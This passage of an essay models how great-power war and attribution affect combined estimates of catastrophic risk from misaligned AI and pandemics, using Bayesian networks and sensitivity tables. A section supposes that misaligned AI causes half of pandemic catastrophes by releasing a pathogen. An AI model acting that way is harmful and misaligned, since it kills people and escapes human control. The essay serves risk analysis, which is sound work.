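Preventing all great-power wars would lower the total risk from 13.0% to 11.3%, a reduction of 1.7 points. Preventing every pandemic catastrophe would lower it to 10%, a reduction of 3.0 points. Ending great-power war would therefore reduce the total risk by more than half as much as ending pandemic catastrophes, mostly by reducing risk from AI and pathogens at the same time. A table that listed 10% for AI and 3.4% for pandemics would not show this effect.

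Reducing the chance of war helps even if it isn't eliminated, since each percentage point of reduction lowers total risk by 0.087 percentage points. Halving the chance of war, from 20% to 10%, lowers total risk about as much as cutting AI risk by 0.9 percentage points in both war and peace.

These gains assume that war causes the whole difference between the wartime and peacetime risks. But distrust between governments might both cause wars and make AI and pandemics more dangerous. Ord allows for such common causes by distinguishing between knowing that there will be no war and pressing a button to prevent one. If war causes only half of the difference, preventing it lowers the total to 12.2%, a gain of 0.9 points.

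The score used for conditional trees would not reveal this opportunity. In the example, preventing war removes 13% of the risk, but learning whether a war will happen resolves only 1.3% of the uncertainty about whether either catastrophe will occur. The second figure is low because catastrophes can happen without a war and usually do not happen even with one. The score is useful for deciding what to forecast or monitor, but it is a poor guide to what to prevent.

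### When misaligned AI causes the pandemics

Now drop the war node and keep the overall risks at 10% and 3.4%. This time, half of the pandemic catastrophes are also caused by misaligned AI, for example because a system releases a pathogen. Both rows include these futures, which make up 1.7% of the total. If the remaining pandemics happen only where there is no AI catastrophe:

total = 10% + 3.4% − 1.7% = 11.7%

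Adding the rows gives 13.4%, which is 1.7 points above the correct total of 11.7%. If the remaining pandemics were independent of AI catastrophes, the total would be about 11.5%.

In this example, attribution affects the total far more than the common cause does. Counting the AI-caused pandemics twice puts the total off by 1.7 points, while ignoring the common cause and assuming independence puts it off by only 0.04. The common cause does matter for setting priorities, because preventing war would lower the total by 1.7 points, which the separate rows don't show.

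Attribution also affects priorities somewhat. Preventing all the pandemics lowers the total by 3.4 points if misaligned AI would fail without a pathogen, but by only 1.7 if it would use another weapon.

One network can include both interactions. Suppose that misaligned AI causes a pandemic in 17% of its catastrophes, and that the probability of other pandemics is half its original value, 3.5% with war and 1.25% without. If the AI risks stay at their original values, the total risk is 11.5%, and preventing war lowers it to 10.1%. This version requires six estimates, one more than the version with war alone and four more than the two rows.

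### When the comparison reverses

Whatever links the two risks, the total depends on how often they coincide:

total = AI risk + pandemic risk × (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of pandemic catastrophes that happen in futures with an AI catastrophe. It is 10% if the risks are independent, 11% in the war example, and 50% if AI causes half of the pandemics. War would have to bring the two risks together in half of the pandemic futures to affect the overlap as much as AI-caused pandemics do.

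The following cases all keep a 20% chance of war and overall risks of 10% and 3.4%:

| AI risk with war / without | Pandemic risk with war / without | Share that coincide | Total | Total without war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% / 9% | 7% / 2.5% | 11% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| 34% / 4% | 13% / 1% | 27% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 50% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 6% / 11% | 7% / 2.5% | 9% | 13.1% | 13.2% |

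With the original inputs, the common cause produces more overlap than attribution only if misaligned AI causes fewer than about 11% of the pandemics. In the second row, where war is much more dangerous, this threshold rises to 27%. The threshold reaches 50% only when both catastrophes are impossible without a war. A rarer but more dangerous common cause could raise it further.

Larger risks make it easier for a common cause to matter more than a direct causal link. Suppose war has a 50% chance, AI risk is 80% with war and 20% without it, and pandemic risk is 60% with war and 20% without it. The overall risks are then 50% for AI and 40% for pandemics, and the total is 64%. Assuming independence would give 70%, an error of six points. If AI caused half of the pandemics instead, the total would be exactly 70%, so assuming independence would cause no error. Ignoring common causes when calculating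 a total is usually safe only for readers who think catastrophe is unlikely.

In the last row of the table, war lowers AI risk, perhaps by destroying chip factories and giving researchers more time. The two overall risks are the same as before and the total hardly differs, but preventing war now makes humanity slightly less safe. Two analysts could therefore agree on every entry in a table like Ord's and still disagree about whether peace would reduce the total risk.

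### Does the model add false precision?

Multiplying guesses to two decimal places can make them look like measurements. Nobody knows whether a great-power war would raise AI risk by five points or by one. Experts' guesses can also be biased, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure.

One reply is to give each estimate as a range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that a network in which every variable has a probability distribution avoids the overconfidence of single figures. This helps only if the ranges reflect how uncertain the experts are. An expert who cannot say whether a risk is 5% or 15% may not know how wide the range should be either, so the range may also be falsely precise.

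A better reply is to check which conclusions survive large errors. Halving or doubling all four of the catastrophe probabilities in the war example gives:

| Catastrophe probabilities | Total | Total if independent | Total without war | Share of risk removed by preventing war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 6.61% | 6.62% | 5.69% | 14% |
| As in the example | 13.02% | 13.06% | 11.28% | 13% |
| Doubled | 25.30% | 25.44% | 22.10% | 13% |

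The total varies almost fourfold, so 13.02% is far too precise for a forecast. The second decimal place is there only to show how small the correction for dependence is. That correction stays small as the total varies, and preventing war always removes about an eighth of the risk.

Separate rows also rely on assumptions about dependence, whether an analyst adds them or uses the product formula. A network replaces these assumptions with estimates that others can dispute one by one and analysts can revise when evidence arrives. If a laboratory trial showed that AI gave people less help making pathogens than expected, analysts could lower the pandemic estimates and recalculate everything else.

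Detailed models may also make the experts' task easier. Krys, who has run workshops to collect estimates for AI risk models, thinks that experts give better answers to narrow questions than to broad ones. He treats combining those answers reliably as a separate issue. The incoherent forecasts in the conditional trees study suggest that combining the answers deserves at least as much attention as collecting them.

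These replies do not address the possibility that the diagram is wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios is often as contested as the values of the inputs. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* similarly observes that experts on emerging technologies disagree about basic causal mechanisms. In the war example, the case for preventing war held when every risk was doubled, but not when war's effect on AI risk was reversed. A range around the original estimates would have revealed this only if it included the possibility that war makes AI safer.

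It therefore makes sense to calculate the result under several diagrams and have experts focus on the differences that change a decision. Here, the most important estimates would be the risk from misaligned AI if a great-power war happens and the risk if it does not.
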